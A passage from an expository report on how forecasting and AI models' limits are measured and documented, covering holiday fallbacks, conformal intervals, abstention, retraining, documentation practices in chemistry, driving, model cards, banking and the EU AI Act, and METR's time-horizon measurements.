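Chronos-2 alone scores 0.69. The fallback changes this overall score only slightly, but it cuts the holiday error by 31%. When Kreusel and colleagues instead gave Chronos-2 good calendar features, its holiday error fell to 1.23 and its overall error to 0.64. Adding a missing input is better than working around it, so this fallback mainly suits users who can't change a model's inputs.

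The calculation also assumes that the switch happens on every holiday and no other day. A calendar can ensure that, but a detector will make mistakes. Switching to the averages lowers the error by 0.69 on a holiday and raises it by 0.45 on an ordinary day, so it reduces the overall error only if at least 40% of flagged days are holidays (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.69)).

Suppose a detector catches every holiday but also flags 5% of ordinary days. In a year it flags 12 holidays and about 18 ordinary days, so holidays make up about 40% of the flagged days. The fallback then brings almost no overall benefit.

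Shifting gradually from one forecasting method to another avoids some of the harm of a false alarm. *When to Trust Memory* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches past records for periods similar to the present one. If the match is close and the later outcomes agree with one another, the system relies on those outcomes. Otherwise it gives more weight to a forecast made mainly from current readings. The check for agreement matters for holidays, because similar Tuesday evenings can come before a working day or before Christmas. Lv and colleagues report better accuracy than competing methods on traffic, energy and river data with shifting conditions. However, current readings also look normal on the eve of a holiday, so giving them more weight doesn't solve the problem.

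### Wider intervals

A forecaster can keep the model and report more uncertainty by giving an interval, such as "920 to 1,080 vehicles", instead of a single number. Giving an interval is more honest if such intervals contain the actual count as often as the forecaster claims. The share of intervals that contain the actual count is called coverage.

Conformal prediction builds such intervals around any model's forecasts. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, set out the usual version, split conformal prediction. A developer trains the model on one part of the data and uses it to predict a second part, the calibration set. The next step is to sort the n absolute errors on that set from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 1 − α, the developer takes the error at position

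(1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

and adds and subtracts this error, q, from every new forecast. With 99 calibration days and a target of 90%, q is the 90th smallest error. If that is 80 vehicles, a forecast of 1,000 becomes 920 to 1,080.

The method assumes that the calibration days and the new day are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new day's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The method doesn't assume anything about the shape of the error distribution.

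This is a guarantee about days in general. Suppose the 99 calibration days include three holidays, and they have the three largest errors. The 90th smallest error then belongs to an ordinary day. The interval covers 90 of the 96 ordinary days and none of the holidays. More generally, if holidays are 3.4% of cases and the interval misses all of them, coverage on other days has to be only 93.2% for the average to come out right:

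0.966 × 93.2% + 0.034 × 0% = 90.0%

A developer who checks only the average will find exactly the target coverage. The average also depends on the mix of days. In a week with two public holidays, the same interval's coverage is 5/7 × 93.2%, or about 67%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the general problem that coverage falls below the target when more of the new cases come from a group with larger errors.

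### Coverage by regime

The direct remedy is to calibrate each regime separately. The developer sorts only the errors from past holidays and uses the resulting q only on holidays. If future holidays are exchangeable with past ones, the 90% guarantee applies to holidays as a group.

Calibrating a separate interval for holidays takes more holidays than most calibration sets contain. With n holidays, the interval is set by the error at position (1 − α)(n + 1) in the sorted list, rounded up. That position can be no higher than n, so a 90% interval requires at least nine holidays and a 95% interval at least 19. With fewer, the method gives an interval of infinite width. With 12, such as a year of holidays in Madrid, the position for a 90% interval is 0.9 × 13 = 11.7, which rounds up to 12, so the largest of the 12 errors sets the width. Coverage also depends on which 12 holidays were in the set.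 About one such set in ten would give an interval that covers less than 83% of future holidays (0.1^(1/12) = 0.825).

Grouping similar holidays provides more examples, but all the holidays in a group then get the same interval width. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) weights each past error by the probability that it came from a regime like the present one, rather than sorting errors into firm groups.

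A better forecast is more useful than a wide interval. If a model without a holiday flag always forecasts about 400 vehicles too many on holidays, its 90% interval has to extend at least 400 vehicles in each direction. With the flag, the interval might need to extend only 100.

### Intervals that adjust over time

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) changes the width of the interval as outcomes arrive. It replaces the fixed α with a working value that changes after every forecast:

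αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed. With a target α of 0.1 and γ of 0.01, each miss lowers the working value by 0.009, which widens the next interval. Each hit raises it by 0.001.

Stocker and colleagues tested this on simulated series of 900 points, split equally into training, calibration and test sets. In one set of simulations, the average level rose by one standard deviation of the noise at the first test point and stayed there. They kept the forecasting model fixed, so only the intervals could adjust. With a target of 90%, split conformal prediction covered about 84% of the test points. Using only the 50 latest calibration errors did worse, at 81%, because those also came from before the shift. ACI stayed near 90% at all three speeds they tried. The paper reports the same success for two versions that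 give recent calibration errors more weight. That is hard to explain because, as the paper describes the method, those errors also came from before the shift.

The new level lasted for all 300 test points, which gave ACI time to adjust. A holiday gives it much less. Suppose every hour from 6 a.m. has a larger error than any in a calibration set of 300, and γ is 0.01. Eleven misses in a row lower the working α from 0.1 to 0.001, which makes the interval infinitely wide, and the first hour it covers begins at 5 p.m. After the holiday, α needs about 100 hits to return to 0.1, so the intervals stay too wide for roughly four days. A larger γ speeds up both changes but makes the intervals unstable on ordinary days.

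ACI guarantees that average coverage reaches the target in the long run. The guarantee holds for any sequence of data, as *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes, but it is again an average over all regimes. No method can promise coverage at the moment of an unforeseen change. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) points out that an interval must be set before the outcome arrives, and a sudden shift can make the interval miss with probability close to one.

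When a change is foreseeable, a developer can avoid relearning the adjustment each time. The method in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) keeps a separate working α for each state and switches when it predicts a change of state. If the prediction is right, the method starts from the α it last used in that state, which is normally closer to the right value than the one it was just using. For public holidays, the prediction can come from the calendar.

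A record of misses can also help detect a change in conditions. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) compares actual coverage with the target over many blocks of time. Using several starting points matters because periods with too many misses can cancel out periods with too few in a single long average.

### Declining to predict

A model can also abstain, which means giving no prediction for a flagged case and leaving the decision to a person or another procedure. This makes sense when

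chance of a serious error × cost of that error > cost of the alternative

Suppose a badly wrong traffic plan costs €5,000, and an analyst can prevent that loss by spending €200 of working time on the day's forecast. Abstaining is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a serious error is above 4%. The detector that flagged 12 holidays and 18 ordinary days was barely worth using with the fallback, but with an analyst, the 30 manual forecasts cost €6,000 a year and prevent losses of up to €60,000. These savings depend on the analyst doing better than the model on unusual days and having time to examine the flagged days.

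In a lasting break, a model may have to abstain on every case, and then its owner might as well switch it off. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used model from the software company Epic Systems that alerts staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a letter, Finlayson and colleagues report that the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and caused spurious alerts. Fever had become a common sign of COVID-19, so it no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis as it had before, which is a relation shift in this report's terms. The hospital's committee for clinical AI, chaired by one of the letter's authors, made the decision.

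The first warning came from nurses, who complained of too many sepsis alerts, and their hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). Wong and colleagues then counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems. Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

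A statistical alarm might not have been much faster. If the cumulative-sum rule is applied to the weekly share of patients with alerts, with k at 0.5, h at 5 and the eight weeks before the first case as the baseline, it gives an alarm only after the third week of the pandemic. Daily readings could have shortened the delay. The choice of measure also matters. In the second week, the share of patients with an alert had already begun to rise, but the total number of alerts was still normal because the hospitals had fewer patients.

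The counts don't prove that the alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they note that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Their argument for being able to disable alerts quickly does not depend on the alerts being wrong, because even accurate alerts can overwhelm staff, and hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis. Switching the model off may also have led staff to find some cases of sepsis later than they would have with an alert. Neither publication estimates how many.

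### Retraining, and returning to normal

If the new conditions last, the model eventually has to learn them. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates how a sepsis model trained on intensive-care records from 2008–2010 performs without updates. For every 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, it missed one more case of sepsis and gave seven more false alarms than in its original period.

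Retraining a model requires data from the new conditions, which take time to collect, and a new test. Data from a place where conditions changed earlier can shorten the wait. Italy went into lockdown before France in 2020, and Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, used Italian data to anticipate the change in French electricity demand. They also adjusted their models continually as new French data arrived. These models had significantly lower errors than traditional ones.

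A model risks learning a regime that is about to end. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) describes year-ahead forecasts for France and Germany. Those issued during the lockdowns of spring 2020 carried the low demand of those weeks forward and stayed unrealistically low for much of the year. Adding the lockdown dates afterwards reduced the average error in France, but another model still did better there.

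An example shows when adapting is worthwhile. A road carries 1,000 vehicles at 8 a.m. on ordinary days and 600 in an unusual regime. One forecast stays at 1,000. A second moves a tenth of the way towards each new count. Its error shrinks by 10% a day during the regime, but the forecast is too low when traffic returns to normal. A third does the same but goes back to 1,000 as soon as the regime ends. The table adds up the daily errors, including those made after the return to normal.

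| Length of the regime | Stays at 1,000 | Adapts | Adapts, then restores the old forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| 30 days | 12,000 | 7,661 | 3,830 |
| A year, with no return | 146,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Adapting to a single holiday doubles the total error. For a regime that ends, adapting is better than doing nothing only from the 17th day onwards. A forecast that adapted faster would reach that point sooner, but it would also follow random changes on ordinary days. Restoring the old forecast is never worse than the other two choices in this example, a strong reason to keep a copy of the old model when training a new one. In practice, someone also has to notice that the old conditions have returned. After a month-long regime, the first day of delay adds an error of about 383 vehicles and the second about 345, and the daily error keeps shrinking as the forecast readjusts.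 Monitoring the old model's errors while another model makes the forecasts would show when to switch back.

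## How different fields write down a model's limits

Most people who use a model did not build it. A traffic planner who buys a forecast will not know to distrust it on public holidays unless the developer has documented that limit or the software switches to a fallback automatically. Chemists, carmakers, AI developers and banks each record such limits differently. A chemicals regulator is supposed to disregard most predictions made outside a model's stated limits, but many developers who share AI models online never state any.

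### Chemistry

Companies that register a chemical in the European Union must describe its hazards, and for some properties they can submit a model's prediction instead of a laboratory test. These models, called (quantitative) structure–activity relationships, or (Q)SARs, estimate a property such as toxicity to fish from a substance's molecular structure.

In 2004, the chemicals committees of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on principles for judging these models. Under these principles, a model for regulatory use should have a defined endpoint (the property it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, "a defined domain of applicability" and suitable measures of its accuracy. If possible, it should also have an explanation of the mechanism behind its predictions.

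The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) turns these principles into checklists. It describes the applicability domain as the range of chemical structures and predicted values in which a model "makes predictions with a given reliability". This is close to a domain of validity, but in practice developers often set the boundary by how close a substance is to the training data. The OECD doesn't prescribe a method, but developers must define the domain in enough detail for a regulator to work out how a particular substance relates to it.

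The developer describes the model and its domain on one standard form, and the company that uses the model describes each prediction on another. The regulator then checks both using checklists. ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, tells companies they do not need to submit these checklists because regulators will complete them.

Regulators check each prediction as well as the model because they have found that a valid model can still give unacceptable predictions. They ask whether the company entered the right input, whether the substance is inside the model's domain, whether the prediction is reliable and whether it suits the regulatory purpose. They can record low, medium or high uncertainty for each item on the checklist.

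Suppose a developer states that a model of toxicity to fish covers organic substances with a molecular weight between 50 and 500, but not those containing metals. A company submits a prediction for a substance with a molecular weight of 320, which is within the range, but the substance contains tin and is therefore excluded. According to the OECD, such predictions "should not be considered further" unless there is a valid justification, for instance that nobody can test the substance in a laboratory and the regulator still needs a number. When a substance is near the boundary, the regulator has more discretion and can consider how well the model predicts similar substances.

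The OECD also notes that a model generally performs better when its domain is narrower. In the invented road example, leaving out public holidays lowers the average error from about 51 vehicles an hour to 40. Excluding holidays is legitimate as long as the developer tells users that the lower figure leaves them out.

The process seems weakest at judging whether the developer set the model's limits correctly. The framework omits guidance on measuring a model's accuracy on new substances because scientists do not agree on how to do it. Some commercial developers also keep their training data or algorithm confidential. A regulator with access to the software can still rerun a prediction, but getting the same number doesn't show that it is correct.

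The current edition, the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* of 2024, adds a reporting form for conclusions that combine several predictions.

### Automated driving

Carmakers record the limits of an automated driving system as its operational design domain. SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation, describes this as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". These conditions may restrict place, weather and time of day, or require that certain kinds of traffic be absent. Under a United Nations framework, manufacturers should document at least the road types, area, speed range, weather and light conditions. The international standard ISO 34503 provides a common vocabulary for the conditions and sorts them into scenery, environment and moving objects such as other vehicles.

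An operational design domain lists the conditions engineers designed a system to handle, while a domain of validity covers only the conditions where someone has shown that a model works. A manufacturer that lists light rain in a vehicle's operational design domain still has to test the vehicle in light rain to learn how often the vehicle makes mistakes. Chemists define a model's applicability domain from its training data, so the three boundaries can fall in different places for the same model.

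Many of a vehicle's limits are easy to program. A digital map gives the type of road, and the car measures its own speed. Weather is harder because "heavy rain" needs a sensor and a threshold, and the rain may interfere with the sensor.

What happens at the boundary depends on the level of automation. At Level 3 of the SAE scale, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system must bring the vehicle to a safe state if nobody takes over.

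UN Regulation No. 157 sets rules for one type of Level 3 system, which keeps a car in its lane on motorway-like roads. The driver can switch it on only when the required conditions hold. When the car is about to leave those conditions, the system asks the driver to take over, and if the driver does not respond, the car slows down and stops with its hazard lights on. An authority must approve the system before the manufacturer can sell it in countries that apply the regulation. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

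Driver-assistance systems, which require the driver to watch the road at all times, can have written limits that the software doesn't enforce. In March 2019, a Tesla running on Autopilot hit a truck that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Tesla had not designed Autopilot for roads with cross traffic, but that the software allowed the driver to use it there. The board listed Tesla's failure to restrict the system to suitable conditions as a factor in the crash. It had already recommended such restrictions after a similar crash in 2016.

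Tesla told the investators that operational limits of this kind do not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it. This division of responsibility is coherent, but it relies on drivers knowing the limits and always following them. A car that can identify the road from a map could enforce the limit more reliably than the driver can.

### Model cards

AI developers describe their models in model cards, which are short documents published with the models. Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the format in 2019. Several works break it into fields, including *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026).

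 The fields in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* include primary intended uses, primary intended users and out-of-scope uses.

Developers publish most of these cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Its template has entries for out-of-scope use, for "Bias, Risks and Limitations", and for the factors by which a developer breaks down test results. In that last entry, the developer of a traffic model could list holidays as a factor and report results for them separately. The developer writes the card, and nobody has to approve it before other people download the model.

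*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 model pages on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Only 32,111 had a model card, though these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search found a training section in 74.3% of the cards but a limitations section in only 17.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% had a limitations section.

Only 27.2% of the limitations sections that developers had filled in discussed weaknesses of the model, and 30.1% discussed weaknesses of its data. Since 17.4% of all cards had a filled-in limitations section, fewer than 5% of all cards had one that discussed the model's own weaknesses. Among the top 100, about nine in ten limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is not for production use. Such a disclaimer doesn't give users a condition they can check.

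Writing a model card doesn't take long. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking an average of 40 minutes each. Liang and colleagues found that downloads of these models rose moderately compared with similar models. Forty minutes is enough time to write up what someone already knows about a model, but not to measure its error in rare conditions.

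### Later audits

Model cards have become more common since 2022. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a 2025 analysis, found them for about two thirds of models on Hugging Face.

 
Half of the cards in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) were no longer than 238 words.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the closest available update on how often limitations are recorded. The study used a program to convert the pages of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into structured lists of facts. The program found technical limitations recorded for 16.7% of the models. The share was 49% for models with both a linked paper and a named dataset, and 7% for models with neither.

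The 16.7% is close to the 17.4% from 2022, but the two studies used different samples and software, so they cannot establish a trend. The program also found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. That is hard to believe because other audits found such statements easily, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program's extraction method may affect which fields appear. The program may also have missed some limitations.

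People who read the cards themselves have also reached very different results. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, had four annotators check the cards of the 500 most downloaded sentiment analysis models, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral. They found no information on out-of-scope use for 99% of the models. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60 of 100 cards, but do not explain how they chose the cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports a keyword check of 18 popular cards, 12 of which had a section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

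In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

| Audit | Sample | Content counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, 2022 | Limitations section | 17.4% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 sentiment models, 2024 | Out-of-scope use | 1% |
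| Kadasi and colleagues | The same 500 models | Bias, risks and limitations | 4% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | Out-of-scope use | About 60% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 open-weight models, January 2026 | Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models, 2026 | Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular cards | Intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% |

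Much of the spread probably comes from the choice of models. In the sentiment study, the top 100 models had more than 99.99% of all downloads, so most of the other 400 were hardly used. The spread also depends on what each study counts as an answer. A warning that a model may produce harmful text is safety information, but it doesn't help a user predict when the model will be wrong. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consist of such general warnings, without the tests or observed failures behind them.

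Some missing information may be in other documents. *ES-Trace* (2026), an audit of how developers of code-writing models report the ethical sourcing of their data, found that following the links in a card uncovered disclosures that the card left out. The same could be true of limitations, especially for models with a research paper, but a user in a hurry may still read only the card.

The audits mostly check whether developers wrote something, not whether it is correct. Kadasi and colleagues came closer to testing correctness by running the sentiment models themselves. About 88% of the models with a usable published score scored lower in the new tests than on their cards. Kadasi and colleagues treat this as overstatement by the developers, but the tests often used different data from the developers' own, so even honestly reported scores could have fallen.

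The models had an average F1 score of 0.41 on 1,000 new comments from Reddit, an online forum, compared with an average of 0.74 among developers' published scores. The human annotators often disagreed about how to label a comment, which may have lowered the new scores. Even so, a drop this large suggests that a published score is a poor guide to a model's accuracy on other kinds of text, and very few of the cards warned users of this.

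### Use policies and licences

Some developers add an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Chae and colleagues found one for 106 of their 500 models (21.2%). These policies mainly concern harm, so they set a different kind of limit from a domain of validity, and a model might be useless at a permitted task or very accurate at a forbidden one.

Restrictions on how a model may be used are often of doubtful legal force. About 61% of the models had a permissive open-source licence, such as Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights to use and change the model for any purpose. If the developer publishes a separate policy that forbids certain uses, the licence may override it. US courts have also been reluctant to enforce terms that a user could reach only through a link and may never have seen. And once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer usually cannot see how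 they use it.

A limit on accuracy depends less on enforcement than a ban on fraud, which someone planning fraud has a reason to ignore. The user normally has a reason to respect a limit on accuracy, since a planner, for example, gains nothing from a bad holiday forecast. A clear warning about accuracy can therefore prevent many errors without legal force, provided that the person who reads it would also be harmed by an error.

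### Banks and the EU's AI Act

SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was the main US guidance on models in banking until 17 April 2026, when three agencies replaced it. The Federal Reserve published the new guidance as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new text retains the idea that users need "a clear understanding of a model's limitations". The bank documents its own models, including their assumptions and choice of data. Validation should then identify the models' limitations and clarify appropriate uses. The agencies want reviewers with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to challenge the developers and get changes made. These reviewers may work for the same bank.

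Banks normally validate a model before its first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the agencies suggest telling the people affected about the model's limitations, and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank can also extend a model to a new purpose after considering further analysis and controls. This is more permissive than in chemistry, where modelers normally discard predictions outside a model's domain.

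However, the guidance is not binding. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which they describe as new and rapidly evolving. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three agencies, announces a plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems.

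The EU's AI Act takes a stricter approach to systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. Once these rules apply, Article 13 will require providers to supply instructions for use that state the expected accuracy and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. A provider that knew its traffic-signal model made large errors on public holidays would have to disclose them.

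The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to follow the instructions. This gives a written limit legal force that it doesn't have on a model card. But for many high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own compliance before sale, and Article 13 does not require the software to reject cases outside the limits.

### Measurable, enforced and tested limits

The table compares the practices on three points.

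| Practice | Are the limits measurable? | Does software enforce them? | Does an outsider test them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Usually, as ranges of properties or lists of chemical classes | Some programs flag substances; the regulator decides | A regulator checks submitted predictions, mostly from documents |
| Operational design domain | Often for roads and speeds, less so for weather | Yes under UN Regulation No. 157, not always for driver assistance | An approval authority under UN rules; manufacturers certify themselves in the US |
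| Model card | Rarely | No | Only occasional researchers |
| US bank guidance | The bank sets its own thresholds | Not required | Independent reviewers, who may be bank staff |
| Article 13 | Accuracy needs a metric; circumstances may be in words | Not required | Often only the provider before sale |

A developer could write that the invented road model "may be inaccurate in unusual conditions", but a planner couldn't tell which days that covers. "Do not use on public holidays" is better because anyone can check it against a calendar. It would be better still to state the average error, 40 vehicles an hour on ordinary days and 400 on public holidays, along with the number of holidays tested. A planner who can tolerate an error of 60 could then use the model only on ordinary days, while one who can tolerate 500 could also use it on holidays.

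Software can enforce a limit only if it can detect when the limit applies. It can check a calendar for public holidays, but it could not have detected that Bogotá's operator had closed a bus station unless someone entered the closure. For such conditions, a written instruction to a person may be the only safeguard, and the record should name who has to act on it.

Enforcing a limit also doesn't show that it is in the right place. A program that switches off on every public holiday would still run on unusual working days such as 27 December. Finding such a mistake takes outcomes from both sides of the limit, and none of these practices routinely requires an outsider to collect them. A road authority can check this more easily than most users because it has its own traffic counts. Before buying a model, it can run the model on past holidays and late-December working days and compare the errors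 with the developer's statement.

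## What a statement of limits tells a user

A road authority can check a developer's statement against its own traffic counts only if the statement is specific enough. "Accuracy may vary on unusual days" is too vague to check. A checkable record need not be much longer than a page.

### A sample record

The record below is for an invented model that forecasts traffic on one city road and has no holiday flag.

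| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Forecast hourly vehicle counts at midnight for the next 24 hours, to help planners set signal timings |
| Training data | 2022 to 2024; highest hourly count 1,800 |
| Test data | All 365 days of 2025 |
| Bound | Average error of at most 60 vehicles an hour |
| Permitted use | Working days and weekends on which no condition for non-use applies |
| Spread | On nine working days in ten, the day's average error was below 70 |
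| Never tested | Lockdowns, heavy snow, closure of the nearby bridge, a change in tolls |
| Review | 31 January 2027, or earlier if the error alarm goes off or the road layout changes |

The second part gives the error in each regime, in vehicles an hour.

| Regime | Days tested | Average error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working days | 240 | 42 | 39 to 45 |
| Weekends | 104 | 35 | 32 to 38 |
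| Public holidays | 11 | 400 | 320 to 480 |
| Weekdays with planned roadworks | 7 | 150 | 95 to 205 |
| Working days from 27 to 31 December | 3 | 260 | 60 to 460 |

The third part lists the conditions for non-use.

| Do not use the model if | How to detect it | Fallback, and its error |
|---|---|---|
| The day is a public holiday | A program reads the calendar | Average of past Sundays and holidays: 130 |
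| The day is a working day from 27 to 31 December | A program reads the calendar | Average of the same dates in earlier years: 120 |
| Roadworks are planned | The roads office updates a schedule every Friday | An engineer's estimate: not measured |
| An hourly count in the past day exceeded 1,800 | A program compares each count with the limit | An engineer's estimate: not measured |
| Snow is forecast or the bridge is closed | The control room enters it by hand | An engineer's estimate: not measured |
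| Traffic has changed for good, for example after a new toll | A cumulative sum of daily errors passes its threshold | None: stop until someone has retested the model |

The overall error for the year is 55 vehicles an hour, which is within the bound despite the large errors on holidays.

The three working days in late December are harder to classify. Their average error is 260, but the interval is so wide that the true average could be close to the bound. The developer still excludes them because nobody has shown that the error on such days is within the bound.

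Neither measured fallback meets the bound. On holidays the table of averages is about three times as accurate as the model, but a planner who needs an error below 60 on Christmas Day still has no suitable forecast. For roadworks and snow, nobody has measured how accurate an engineer's estimate is. Leaving "not measured" in the record is useful because a reader might otherwise assume that the fallback is safe.

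### Why the record counts as evidence

A developer who has only an overall score cannot fill in the second table, which requires sorting the test days by regime and calculating the errors for each. A completed table is therefore evidence that someone did this work. The developer could have made up the figures, but a buyer can take that possibility into account.

Suppose a buyer believes that half of all developers have tested their models on holidays. Of those who have, 90% publish errors by regime. Of those who haven't, 5% publish invented ones. The chance that a developer with a published table really did the tests is

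0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 95%

If 80% of each group print the line about unusual days, the same calculation gives 50%, which is what the buyer believed before reading the line.

The record also contains claims that could turn out to be false. According to the entry on spread, one working day in ten has an average error of 70 or more. If that is right, and errors on different days are independent, the chance of six or more such days in the next 20 working days is about 1%. An authority that counts six in its first month of use has good reason to reject the claim, or to suspect that traffic has changed. Bad days may cluster, for instance in a wet week, which would make six a little weaker as evidence against the claim. No number of bad days could contradict a statement that accuracy "may vary". The holiday figure takes longer to check, since the city has only 11 holidays a year.

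Two people can read the same figures and correctly make different decisions. The signal planner should not use the model on the 21 excluded days. An engineer who adds up the forecasts to estimate a year's road wear can ignore most of the exclusions. Even if the forecasts are 400 vehicles an hour too high on all 11 holidays, the excess is 105,600 vehicles (400 × 24 × 11), about 1.5% of the traffic on a road that carries 7 million vehicles a year.

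### Honest limits on a poor model

The buyer learned from the calculation that the developer had probably tested the model, but the model may still have done badly. Another developer could publish an equally honest record showing an average error of 250 on working days, and that model would be useless for signal timings on any day of the year.

Developers who keep careful records seem likely to build more accurate models, because they will notice a missing input when they measure errors by regime. The sample record is an exception. Its developer found an error of 400 on holidays and recorded it instead of adding a holiday flag, which would probably have removed much of the error.

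A developer can also make a model look better by narrowing the claim. A record that permits use on only a few days a year might show a very small error. Buyers should therefore check how much of their need the permitted conditions cover. In the sample record, those conditions cover 344 of 365 days, or 94%.

A missing record is weak evidence that a model is bad. An undocumented model may be excellent, but its users can't know in advance where it works.

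### Objections to written limits

A list of conditions in which a model must not be used will omit any that its writers didn't foresee. A list written in 2019, for example, would probably not have included a pandemic. The usual response is to permit only the conditions in which the model has been tested, as an operational design domain does. This excludes unfamiliar conditions by default, but it also excludes some days on which the model would have done well.

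A statement of limits helps less than it seems to. The sample record allows the model to be used on any working day, including the first day of an unforeseen lockdown. Schools were open and buses were running on all 240 working days in the test, but the developer didn't record this because it seemed too obvious. A permitted condition always covers more cases than were tested, so the developer still needs the error alarm, which can go off only after the first bad forecasts.

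Another objection is that developers can avoid blame by warning about everything. Requiring numbers discourages this, because a wrong number hurts the developer whether it is too low or too high. If the developer writes 30 for working days, buyers will soon disprove it with their own counts. If the developer writes 100 to be safe, the planner who needs 60 will buy from someone else. But this works only when competitors have to publish numbers too. A developer who truthfully reports 42 may look bad next to a rival that advertises only "high accuracy", so the requirement probably has to come from a regulator or a large customer.

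People may also ignore even a good record. Where a program can detect the condition, developers can build the limit into the software, so that on 1 May the planner sees the fallback forecast without having to remember anything. The screen must also show that the forecast has switched, or the planner will treat a forecast with an error of 130 as one with an error of 42. These safeguards don't work when people quote a result outside the program that produced it, as they often do with general-purpose AI.

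### Limits on tests of general-purpose AI

The requests that people type into a chatbot have no fixed range, so nobody can sort them into a few regimes, as anyone can with the days of a year. A developer can't list the permitted requests in advance, and users can't measure how far a request is from training data they have never seen. But evaluators can state the limits of what they measured.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete. The unit is the time a human expert needs for the same task. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which can be written as

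P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵇ)

where t is the human's time and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Since 8 May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite".

The reason is a shortage of long tasks. In its January description of the suite, METR (2026) counted 31 tasks of eight hours or more out of 228. If a hypothetical model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks, a curve through those two points gives a horizon of about 13 hours. If it completes 70% of the eight-hour tasks instead, a difference of three successes among 31 tasks, the horizon is about 29 hours.

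Real estimates are similarly uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. In March, one analysis by METR (2026) suggested that correcting errors in those times would shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

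The 16-hour limit applies to the measurement, so these tests can't establish whether a model fails at 20-hour tasks. The limit also doesn't imply that a model performs well on shorter ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A success rate of 50% doesn't help a user whose work resembles the tasks the model always fails.

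The type of task matters even more. In a January list of limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio held for a model with a 12-hour software horizon, its horizon for this kind of computer use would be 7 to 18 minutes.

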